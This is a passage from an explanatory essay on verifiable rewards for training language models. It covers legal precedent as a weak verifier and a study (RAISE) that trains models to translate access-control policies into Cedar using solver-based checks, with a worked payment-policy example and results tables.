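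Courts can also reopen a settled question. *Closing the Loop* mentions Horty's example of a dispute over whether a dredge, a floating machine for digging underwater, was legally a "vessel". A federal appeals court followed its earlier ruling about a similar construction platform and decided that the dredge was not a vessel. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that it was. A kernel that applied the appeals court's precedent would have certified the answer that the Supreme Court later rejected.

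The argument is also weaker outside the common law, since German courts, for instance, are generally free to depart from earlier decisions. And it is of little use for a clause that two companies drafted for a single contract, because a court may never have interpreted it.

### A working example: access-control policies

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) trained models to translate written access-control policies, which determine who may do what with which data, into a formal language called Cedar. In Cedar, a request succeeds if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The researchers used a solver's checks for the reward.

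In one policy, only finance managers may issue payments, and only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, but this last condition does not apply to requests from the company's network. The following translation, shown in simplified form, looks reasonable but is wrong:

```
permit issuePayment
when { financeManager && businessHours && invoiceApproved };

permit issuePayment
when { financeManager && companyNetwork };
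```

The second rule is supposed to remove only the need for an approved invoice. But it also omits the business-hours restriction, so a manager on the company's network can issue payments at midnight.

To find such mistakes, Zhou and colleagues use three kinds of check. Each compares the requests that the model's policy P allows with those that a small reference policy R allows, within a domain D of relevant requests:

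- Ceiling: within D, P allows nothing that R does not allow. This catches policies that are too generous.
- Floor: within D, P allows everything that R allows. This catches policies that are too strict.
- Liveness: within D, P allows at least one request that R allows. This catches policies that block a whole activity.

The two conditions for the German deadline set only a lower limit, so a date that was much too late could pass. Here every scenario has at least one ceiling and one floor, so a policy that allows or forbids everything fails. In the payment scenario, the faulty policy passes four of the five checks and fails the one that forbids payments outside business hours. The solver can then supply a request that shows the mistake.

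### How RAISE trained its models

The dataset contains 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains. Each scenario started as a structured list of rules, which GPT-5.5 turned into English. An automated system then created the checks and a Cedar policy that passed them. Zhou and colleagues used 4,386 scenarios for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 1,039 for reinforcement learning and 375 for testing.

After SFT, nearly all the policies were valid Cedar, but more than half were still wrong. For about a third of the scenarios in reinforcement learning, all eight attempts failed, so ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward had nothing to learn from. The most successful method, RAISE-OC, handles these scenarios as follows:

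1. It finds up to four checks that the largest number of attempts failed.
2. It adds the description of one failed check to the prompt, with a counterexample if there is one, and does the same separately for each of the others.
3. The model writes eight new policies with these hints, and each policy must pass all the checks to earn the reward.
4. Training updates the model as if it had received only the original prompt.

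The last step matters because the finished model will not get hints. Training weights each token by

ratio = (probability of the token without the hint) / (probability with the hint when the model wrote it).

If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the hint and 0.25 without it, the ratio is 0.5. Policies that the model would hardly ever write without the hint therefore have little influence.

The table shows the percentage of test scenarios in which the policy passed every check. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.60% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.67%, with no special training and one attempt per scenario.

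| Training | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with detailed instructions | 2.67 | 28.80 |
| SFT | 42.93 | 46.40 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | 43.47 | 44.80 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a reward for the share of checks passed | 42.13 | 46.93 |
| SFT, then RAISE-OC | 46.93 | 48.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning on verified examples produced most of the improvement. RAISE-OC then helped the smaller model solve 15 more scenarios and the larger model six more. Zhou and colleagues trained each version only once, so the larger model's gain of six could be due to chance.

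The fourth row is relevant to the graded reward in *Closing the Loop*. Rewarding the share of checks passed made almost no difference: one model solved three fewer scenarios and the other solved two more. Partial credit can also mislead, since the payment policy would earn most of the reward for passing four of five checks despite a serious security hole. Two other methods also brought no meaningful improvement, even though they used the same descriptions of failed checks as RAISE-OC, so how training uses the feedback seems to matter more than the amount.

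The checks helped more when the finished model could see their results than when they were used for training. After SFT, the smaller model solved 64% of the scenarios when it received the failed checks and could revise its policy, compared with 46.93% after training with RAISE-OC. However, this revision requires someone to prepare checks for every new policy in advance, which the model trained with RAISE-OC does not need.

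The comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 favours the trained models because the same process created the training and test scenarios, so the trained models may have learned how it resolves ambiguous wording. On CedarBench, which has 221 independently constructed scenarios, RAISE-OC raised the smaller model's score from 39.37% after SFT to 43.44%. The pass-or-fail reward reached 42.53%, only two scenarios fewer. Zhou and colleagues did not test the frontier models on CedarBench.

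### Why it works for access control

Cedar's designers limited what the language can express so that a solver can decide whether a policy passes a check for every possible request at once. Programs in ordinary programming languages can behave in ways that no general method can predict, so developers usually test them on examples.

The facts are also simple. Each scenario lists the available data, such as whether an invoice has been approved or a request arrives during business hours. The application supplies these values, so the policy doesn't have to define "business hours". Zhou and colleagues also left out rules that depend on unrecorded past events or on totals across many records. By contrast, the hardest question in a Commerce Clause analysis is whether an activity is economic, and no database records the answer.

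The solver still can't confirm that the checks match the English policy. Zhou and colleagues had a language model review a sample of the scenarios and then reviewed some of those themselves. If a check is wrong, the reward favours policies that are wrong in the same way, as with the deadline.

The most promising result comes from a simulated organization with fixed data fields and six actions, such as reading, sharing and approving documents. Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1,024 combinations of the organization's rules, using a different method in which a copy of the model that could see the correct policy acted as the teacher. The smaller model solved 7.81% of 256 new combinations before training and 94.92% afterward. A company that wanted to do the same would need about a thousand policies with reliable checks, all written in its own vocabulary.
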